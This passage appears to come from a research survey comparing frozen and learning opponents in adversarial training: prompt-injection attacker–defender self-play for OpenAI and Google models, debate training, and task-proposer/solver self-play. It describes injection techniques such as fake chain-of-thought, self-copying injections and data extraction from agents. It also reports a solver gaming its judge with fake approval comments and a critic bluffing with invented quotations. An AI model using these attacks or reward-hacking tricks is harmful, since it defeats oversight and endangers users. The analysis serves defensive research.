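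1. The training program picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, and gives the attacker some information about the task.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the defender's replies to the drafts.
4. The program checks that the attack and the scenario are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
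5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because of step 3, the defender trains on only one attack even if the attacker tests twenty drafts. That attack is usually the draft that worked best in testing, so the defender rarely trains on failed drafts.

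The validity check in step 4 uses both ordinary code and language-model judges. For instance, an attack may have to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay below a certain length. Without such checks, the attacker could learn to win by changing things that no outsider could change.

The rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites, because both sides fail if the defender ignores the injection but doesn't complete its task. A defender that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious loses reward, which discourages the blanket refusal that La Malfa and colleagues warned about.

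### Frozen and learning attackers compared

OpenAI ran its controlled comparison on a smaller scale, using direct injections. The defender received a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make the defender break it. In the self-play run, the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, and the attacker started as an internal model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

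OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model, prompted to write attacks
- a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender
- an attacker that learned during the run

The defender learned in all three cases. OpenAI measured average resistance to direct injections on held-out tests. The defender that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and finished with the highest resistance.

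The second frozen attacker makes this a better test than a comparison with fixed prompts, because it could adjust each attack to the defender. Training against it still produced a weaker defender than training against the learning attacker, so adapting within an episode evidently did not fully substitute for learning across episodes.

The learning attacker had two advantages that the experiment doesn't separate. Reinforcement learning made the attacker better at writing attacks in general, and also let it keep adjusting as the defender changed. An attacker that OpenAI had strengthened and then frozen would have had only the first advantage. OpenAI reports only how well these defenders resisted attacks, not how useful they remained. Usefulness was the weak point of MAGIC's frozen-attacker run.

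During the self-play run, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack, and the attacker then moved on to another. It started with simple attempts to override the rules and later used more complex attacks, including the fake chain of thought, which imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. Tava's weaker defender never forced such changes in the type of attack.

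### One defender or nine

OpenAI also trained attackers without training the defender alongside them. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. In the self-play run, by contrast, later attackers were generally better against defenders from every stage. OpenAI gives no figures for the attacker-only result, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found in Self-RedTeam.

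A learning defender did not reliably keep the attacks varied either. In early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that using many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, made the attacker search for the weaknesses of the particular model it faced.

In one demonstration, OpenAI trained a single attacker against nine frozen defenders. After training, OpenAI tested the attacks that had worked against each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders. The drop in success may exaggerate the tailoring, because an attack selected for succeeding once will sometimes fail on a second attempt, even against the same model.

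The attacker often became repetitive when trained against one learning defender but developed specialized attacks against nine frozen ones. The variety of opponents may matter more than whether they learn. This comparison is informal, but it is some of the best evidence so far for using a pool of opponents with language models. OpenAI did not report a run with nine learning defenders, which would help separate the effect of the number of opponents from that of freezing them.

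### Which models were learning

The table shows which side's weights changed at each stage.

| Stage | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with frozen attackers | Frozen, with or without queries | Learned |
| Comparison with a learning attacker | Learned | Learned |
| Attacker-only training | Learned | Frozen |
| Early self-play with one defender | Learned | Learned |
| Training against nine defenders | Learned | All frozen |
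| Final GPT-Red run | Learned | Unclear |
| Robustness training of GPT-5.6 | Frozen | Learned |

The *GPT-Red* paper doesn't make clear whether the defenders in the final run were frozen or co-trained. It introduces the method as self-play against "simultaneously-trained defender agents", but says that in the final run GPT-Red trained on "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5. Those could have been frozen copies of released models, new copies that kept learning, or a mixture of both, so the final run isn't evidence for either method.

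The *GPT-Red* announcement is clearer about the last stage. OpenAI says it generated the injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished training. The attacker's weights were therefore fixed while GPT-5.6 learned.

OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on GPT-5.6 during this stage. It ranked attacks by strength before choosing which to train on, so it seems to have prepared at least some of them in advance. If so, GPT-5.6's training was closer to learning from a fixed dataset than to playing against a frozen opponent.

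OpenAI had already trained its web browser's agent in this way before GPT-5.6. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that learned by reinforcement learning to find injections that worked on a simulated copy of the agent. OpenAI then trained updated agents against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still succeeded.

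Earlier versions of GPT-Red also supplied attacks for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Across releases, OpenAI was running a slow form of alternating training. An attacker learned to break existing models, its attacks helped train the next model, and a stronger attacker followed. The final attacker's use of several past models also resembles policy-space response oracles, although OpenAI does not say it weighted the opponents by solving for an equilibrium.

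### How well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks

The results depend heavily on where the attacks came from and whether they could adapt to GPT-5.6.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | An attacker that specialized in this type |
| Held-out exercise | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 |
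| Held-out attacks and tasks | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and up to 89% | GPT-Red, including the stronger half of its attacks |
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error | People, with no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6 |

In the fake chain-of-thought test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 both used a high level of reasoning and their production settings. GPT-5.1's robustness training was substantial but did not include attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 is several releases newer and differs in many other ways, so GPT-Red's attacks may not account for the whole improvement. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks, so GPT-5.6 had probably trained on similar examples.

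OpenAI designed the test on held-out attacks to be harder. It measured how often each GPT-Red attack succeeded over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each main area of use and left agentic coding out of this training. GPT-5.6's training carried over to stronger attacks and new tasks, but the model still failed between 11% and almost half of the time, depending on the set.

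The held-out exercise used scenarios modelled on a public competition that played no part in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red attacked each model directly and revised its drafts in response. Its success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would still get through if someone made hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI also tested the models without the safeguards that protect its deployed systems, so the rate in practice should be lower.

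A bigger limitation is that GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out the exercise, so GPT-5.6 had already trained against its style of attack, even though the scenarios were new. The human attacks came from a different source, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. A stronger test would train a new attacker from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI did use over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock harmful help on many topics, but that search covered a different kind of failure.

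OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested the model for unnecessary refusals. This makes it less likely that the model became safer simply by doing less.

### The missing controls

None of the production results has a frozen-attacker control. OpenAI would have had to train a second GPT-5.6 on attacks from a prompted model without attack training to measure what GPT-Red added. Measuring the value of a learning opponent would have required another version, trained against an attacker that kept learning at the same time. Comparisons across releases can't replace these runs, especially since earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train some of the older models.

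The evidence that training made GPT-Red a better attacker is much stronger. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows what the training added. In the competition scenarios, where the target was GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it had only one attempt and couldn't test drafts. It did much better with access to the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, finding a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

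In another exercise, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten held-out tasks. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. These results support training an attacker rather than just prompting one. They don't show whether the defenders should train at the same time, because OpenAI did not compare GPT-Red with a version trained only against frozen defenders.

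### New goals and new attackers

A learning attacker explores only the goals its developer gives it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a type of injection that makes an agent copy the attack into its own output, such as an outgoing email. The Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS reported in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) that OpenAI had added self-copying to the attacker's usual goals. In some tests, both attacker and target derived from the small model GPT-5.4-mini.

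OpenAI observed these attacks only in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, so that future models will learn to resist it. For some new threats, updating an attacker's list of goals may therefore matter more than updating its weights.

OpenAI used the same general approach for GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI measured these rates with GPT-Red's automated evaluations, so the concern about a familiar attacker applies here too.

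Its jailbreak tests address that concern more directly. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Other held-out attackers could respond to the model over several turns, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attackers. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers used to train Astra were still learning during that training.

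### Google's approach with Gemini

Other developers have also trained models on attacks from opponents that do not learn. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper describes reinforcement learning on attacks from people, prompted models or real use as a common method, and cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how Google DeepMind prepared Gemini 2.5.

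Google used three search methods to find successful attacks. In the actor-critic method, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements. Tree search creates several versions of an attack and drops the weak ones. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. Google then showed the successful attacks to another model, which wrote thousands of variations. The attack models' weights did not change.

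The team created examples for Gemini to imitate by adding a warning to the prompt and keeping responses that ignored the attack and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and with further reinforcement learning. Google's search resembles the frozen attacker with query access in OpenAI's comparison, but Google collected its attacks into a dataset before training on them.

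Google then reran the three searches against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each search's best attack extracted a passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
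| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Across the six tests, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Training stopped almost all attacks that relied on random tokens, even with the unfamiliar calendar tool. Tree search, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time with that tool. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it more susceptible to such attacks.

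Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. On a set of 1,799 prompts containing these older attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone. GPT-5.6's perfect score on old human attacks may also overstate its robustness. The exercise with GPT-Red is more informative because the attacker could adapt its drafts to each model.

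Google also tested a defense that required no further training, which was to add a warning to the model's prompt. With Gemini 2.5, the warning reduced the success rate of tree search with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning.

The success rates from Google and OpenAI are not directly comparable, because Google reports the best attack from each search, while OpenAI averages over attempts in its held-out exercise. The models, tasks and attackers also differ, so the lower rates for GPT-5.6 don't show that a learning attacker produces a safer model than Google's search methods. To test that, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, each on attacks from one source, and then attack both with a method that wasn't used to train either.

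## Training debaters against fixed or learning opponents

In debate, unlike in red-teaming, both models try to persuade the judge, so strengthening one of them can make the judge's decisions more or less accurate. A stronger critic may point out real errors that the judge would have missed, or it may find wording that makes the judge reject correct answers.

Suppose a model called Alice writes solutions to mathematics problems, and the judge accepts 90% of her correct solutions and 60% of her wrong ones. Update rules such as GRPO compare attempts at the same problem, so Alice learns from the 30-point difference. A critic called Bob who exposes real errors might lower the two rates to 85% and 20%, widening the difference to 65 points. If Bob instead bluffs equally well against every solution, both rates might fall to 5%, leaving no difference for Alice to learn from. The judge's weights stay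 fixed in all the experiments below, so "frozen" and "learning" refer to the opponent.

### Early debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

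Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The current model debated a copy of itself, and the program chose one side as the learner.
2. At each of the learner's turns, the program sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both.
3. Each speech earned the judge's final confidence in the learner's side, averaged over the debates that followed from it.
4. The program added the resulting pairs of speeches to those from earlier rounds, went back to the starting model, which had only learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4, and trained it on the whole collection.

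Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds, each of which added 7,512 pairs, so the opponent stayed fixed while they collected debates and changed between rounds. Keeping the old pairs resembles the memory in fictitious play, but the newer model only learned from the older model's debates and never debated it.

The final model won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the starting model, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. That model's arguments transferred less well to a different judge, which suggests it had learned the quirks of the judge it trained with.

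The experiment did not test a frozen opponent, and the debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. In one test, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches for both answers from models that had trained without an opponent and had not seen each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, against 77% in real debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single speaker therefore came from the judge seeing a case for each answer.

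### Debate and reward hacking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes the solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The debating model solves slightly fewer before training but soon overtakes the judge.

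The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. About half of each batch trains the model as Alice and the rest trains it as Bob. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable.

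They compared debate with two kinds of training that have no opponent:

| Training | Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Judge reads the solution | 72.63% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | Program checks the final answer | 77.30% |

Training on true answers serves as an approximate ceiling. The share of the distance to that ceiling that debate recovers is

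$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the reported 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, and the no-opponent figure pools three random seeds. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

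After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell without an opponent, even as her reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with debate. This difference matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

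Here $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $s$ is the share that are both correct and accepted. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If Alice then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 69 correct and 27 wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.20. Reward and MCC moved in these directions in the runs without an opponent, while the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer under debate.

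In the transcripts from training without an opponent, Alice began to insert comments into her solutions that imitated the judge or a satisfied Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one late example, Alice miscounted the orders in which a secretary could type a pile of letters, but the judge accepted her solution, which included imagined remarks that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would follow easily. The late solutions from debate training contained no such comments, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

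Part of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower learning. Alice had a quarter of the learning rate and about half the batch, so each step changed her solutions less. She would have needed more steps to discover the judge's weaknesses even without Bob. A run without an opponent at the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower learning.

Other changes to the judge's task did not help. AdvGame had improved its defender by having the judge compare replies, but when Kenton and colleagues had their judge choose between two of Alice's solutions, reward hacking became faster. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to its correctness.

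### How a learning critic exploits the judge

Bob's reward depends only on the judge voting against Alice. He is usually prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but doing so lowers his reward. He often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way late in training when he was instead prompted to give the strongest evidence against Alice. In some late critiques he pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped, and in others he quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problem.

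In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favors long arguments. Alice then receives almost no reward whether her solution is correct or wrong, as with the bluffing critic described earlier. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

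Bob received a penalty for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy did not suffer. A word limit removes one easy way to win while still letting the opponent learn, but it may leave Bob too few words to explain a subtle error.

The judge's ability to check the mathematics also matters. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution, claiming that she had misread the problem, and writing in capitals for emphasis. The judge often believed him. Even so, the judge's correlation with the truth held up better than in training without an opponent, where Alice exploited the weak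 judge very quickly.

Letting Alice answer Bob's critique improved the results further. With this third turn, training with the weakened judge almost matched the accuracy of two-turn debate with the normal judge. Alice also turned to capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to examining mathematical details. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra turn had shown no advantage.

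Alice can still benefit from a dishonest critic. One experiment with the weakened judge prompted Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and her peak accuracy was about the same as with the usual prompts. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse than with the usual prompts.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen3-30B played both solver and critic on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than in training without a critic.

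This combination is possible because the trainer subtracted the average reward for each problem before updating. If the judge accepts only 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. A critic can therefore make the judge much less accurate without removing the solver's incentive to be correct. But the published curves come from one random seed, and no arm used a fixed critic, so they can't show whether the critic's learning helped.

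### The claim that co-training is essential

In one sentence of the DeepMind paper, Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with "frozen API critics" did no better than training without an opponent, and they infer that "co-training Bob with Alice is essential." They don't give accuracy figures for these runs, name the critic model or say how many runs they made. The result is a reason to be cautious about frozen critics, but it doesn't show that co-training is essential, because freezing the critic changed several things at once.

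A frozen critic that was never trained for debate is unskilled as well as unable to adapt. The untrained Bob often conceded, and a frozen Bob with the same prompt would keep doing so throughout the run. Training Alice may have required only a critic that had already learned to object, not one that kept learning alongside her.

The two setups also differ in whether the opponents share weights. In the main experiment, the model that solves problems also practises finding errors in solutions, which may make it a better solver. Replacing Bob with an outside model removes this practice as well as the learning opponent. But sharing weights could also make the model a worse solver, since Kenton and colleagues note that roles with shared weights may interfere with each other.

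The critic's length limit, the learning rate and the share of each batch that trained Alice may also have differed. For example, if the frozen critics were allowed to write long arguments, the judge's preference for such arguments might explain the poor results even if freezing them had no effect.

### When an untrained critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics without training any of the models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge heard only the proposer defend its solution. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

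| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The debaters were better problem-solvers than the judge in all five, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. In the three where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. This pattern is only suggestive, since there were just five pairings. Most of the benefit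 came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges made no measurable difference.

The finding may explain why DeepMind's runs failed. Their debating model started out slightly worse than the judge at solving problems. If it was also no better at spotting errors, a frozen copy would have given the judge little help, whereas a trained Bob would soon have given more. An outside critic could have had the same weakness. If this explanation is right, a frozen critic works if it is skilled enough when the developer freezes it. But Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts, not the effects on training. A critic that helps the judge on today's solutions might stop helping once Alice has learned to write solutions whose errors it misses.

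### Training only the critic

Kenton and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which Bob learned while Alice was a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions used the true answers to calculate Bob's reward.

In one version, Bob earned reward for correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right. Bob learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could find errors. In the other, Bob earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict after reading Bob's argument, and this reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that its verdict was hard to change.

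Alice stayed fixed in both versions, so a changing opponent cannot have caused the slow progress. The difficulty arose when Bob had to convey what he knew through the judge. However, the two reward curves are not directly comparable. Bob also had to defend Alice when she was right and correct her when she was wrong, whereas in ordinary debate he always gains by attacking her.

The version that worked suggests that a developer could train Bob to detect errors on problems with known answers, then freeze him and use him as a critic against Alice on problems without known answers. It is unknown whether his skill would carry over to other subjects, and even if he detects errors well, he may be bad at explaining them to a weak judge.

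### Improving the solver and critic separately

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a way in 2026 to strengthen either side without training. It relies on best-of-$n$ sampling, which means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. From a pool of $N$ answers, the chance of keeping the one ranked $k$-th from the bottom is

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

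The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below $k$. In a pool of 50, the best answer has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. Raising $n$ therefore shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, as reinforcement learning does.

The procedure applies this to both players:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
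2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, best-of-$m$ sampling favors the critiques that lower this estimate most. The average estimate under those critiques becomes the solution's value.
4. Best-of-$n$ sampling favors the solutions with the highest values, and a program checks how often they are correct.

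With $m = 1$, the critic stays as it was, like a frozen opponent. Raising $m$ strengthens it, and raising $n$ strengthens the solver.

The experiment used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, strengthening the solver without a critic made the judge more favorable to its solutions but made those solutions less accurate, a small-scale case of reward hacking. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect. Strengthening the critic from $m = 1$ to $m = 10$ made almost no difference to accuracy in any set.

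Despite the average result, a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by working out a small case in which the program failed. On one of these problems, a solver proposed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique contained no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique used a tree made up of a central point and two neighbors, for which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true value was 4, after which the judge's estimate fell to zero.

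The true value is 5. The walk reaches one neighbor in a single step and then takes four more on average to reach the other. The critique was right to reject the formula, but its own arithmetic was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning, so it could hardly have checked. Even when a stronger critic led the judge to the right verdict, the judge may have been persuaded because the critique sounded precise.

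A follow-up analysis distinguishes between searching extra critiques for the most damaging one and averaging the judge's estimate over all of them. Averaging over an unimproved critic's output helped a lot. Searching added little, except on programming problems where the solver could also reply. A developer with a frozen critic might therefore gain more from sampling several critiques per solution than from training the critic.

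Arcadia Alignment calls the evidence on strengthening critics inconclusive, and that evidence doesn't contradict DeepMind's results. Best-of-10 sampling can only select from critiques that the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make rare tricks common and carry them from one problem to the next. The solver also never clearly exploited the combination of judge and prompted critic, and a learning critic may become useful only once that happens.

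### What a clean comparison would hold constant

A clean test would give every solver the same starting checkpoint, problems, judge and learning rate, and the same number of updates as Alice. All critics would have the same prompt and word limit. Bob would also have his own weights, so that his training couldn't change how Alice solves problems. Only the critic would differ:

| Critic | Compared with | Question |
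|---|---|---|
| Starting model, frozen | No critic | Does any critique help? |
| Critic from a finished debate run, frozen | Starting model, frozen | Does the critic's skill help? |
| Critic that learns during the run | Critic from a finished run, frozen | Does it help if the critic continues to adapt? |

The trained critic should be easy to obtain, since DeepMind's comparison of checkpoints suggests that Bob had largely stopped improving well before the end of training. But he might be too strong for an untrained Alice. If he won every debate at the start, she would have nothing to learn from, and the frozen-critic arm would fail for a reason unrelated to adaptation. Drawing critics from several stages of the earlier run would reduce this risk.

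Each arm would need several random seeds and would have to run well past the point where accuracy peaks in training without an opponent. Alice might do equally well against frozen and learning critics at first, then learn to make errors that the frozen critic always misses. Her reward would keep rising while her accuracy fell, and comparing only peak accuracy would not detect this.

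## Training a model that writes tasks and a model that solves them

Developers usually reward the proposer, the model that writes tasks, for tasks that the solver manages some of the time. If the proposer were rewarded like a debate critic, which gets the most reward when the judge rejects every solution, it would write unsolvable problems. The solver would then learn nothing, because all its attempts would score zero. Under the usual reward, the proposer needs the solver to succeed sometimes, so the two models are only partly opposed.

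### Rewarding hard tasks but not impossible ones

The simplest reward for a proposer is the solver's failure rate. Lu, Wen and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) use it in *Search Self-play* to train a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. To stop the proposer from asking unanswerable questions, they give it an answer to start from, such as a person's name. The proposer searches for facts about that person and writes a question that leads to the name. The same model, acting as solver, tries to answer the question from the documents the proposer found. If it fails, the program discards the question. Otherwise, the solver has to find the answer through its own searches, and the proposer's reward rises with the solver's failure rate.

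This check could pass questions that are unanswerable without the source documents. After reading five biographies, for example, the proposer could ask which person was born earliest. The five documents contain the answer, but a solver searching the whole collection has no way to identify the five people. Lu and colleagues prevented much of this by mixing unrelated documents into the check. Adding four raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 38.2% to 41.6%, but adding seven lowered it to 35.9% because the extra material interfered with the solver's answers during the check.

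Other developers put the limit into the reward itself. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, train agents to carry out long tasks in simulated households, science laboratories and phone apps. The solver attempts each proposed task eight times. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

$$R = 1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$$

A task solved 0 times out of 8 earns $1 - |0 - 1| = 0$. One solved 4 times earns $1 - |1 - 1| = 1$, and one solved all 8 times earns $1 - |2 - 1| = 0$. A task solved 2 or 6 times earns 0.5.

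Tasks of medium difficulty suit GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts get the same result is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 16 attempts, this chance is 85% for a task that the solver completes 1% of the time, and almost zero for one that it completes half the time. Reducing the chance to below 5% for the harder task would take 299 attempts.

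Developers disagree about how hard the tasks should be. *More* (2026) bases the proposer's reward on the solver's failure rate but gives nothing if all eight attempts fail. In its main run, *ANCORA* (2026) rewards only tasks that the solver completes exactly once. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Meta train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. They also give higher rewards for bugs that the solver rarely fixes, but penalize those it always or never fixes. The table shows the proposer's reward for valid tasks by the number of successes in eight attempts.

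| Reward rule | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, if the question passes the check | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *More* | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Liu, Belli and colleagues, difficulty only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| *ANCORA*, main run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exact rule for rewarding the proposer may not matter much. *SPICE* (2025), whose proposer writes questions about real documents, compares several rules. Its own rule, based on how widely the solver's answers vary, gave an average score of 44.9, compared with 43.6 for R-Zero's rule. When Wei and colleagues rewarded their proposer only for producing a valid bug, whatever its difficulty, the solver did almost as well as with a reward based on difficulty. They suspect that one success rate, estimated from a few attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what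 made a bug hard.

### One side learns at a time

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed at Tencent, set the pattern that many later systems follow. Its proposer and solver learn in turns:

1. The solver is frozen. The proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and GRPO updates the proposer.
2. The proposer is frozen. It writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times.
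3. The program keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the most common answer.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning reward when it gives the most common answer.
5. The updated solver goes back to step 1.

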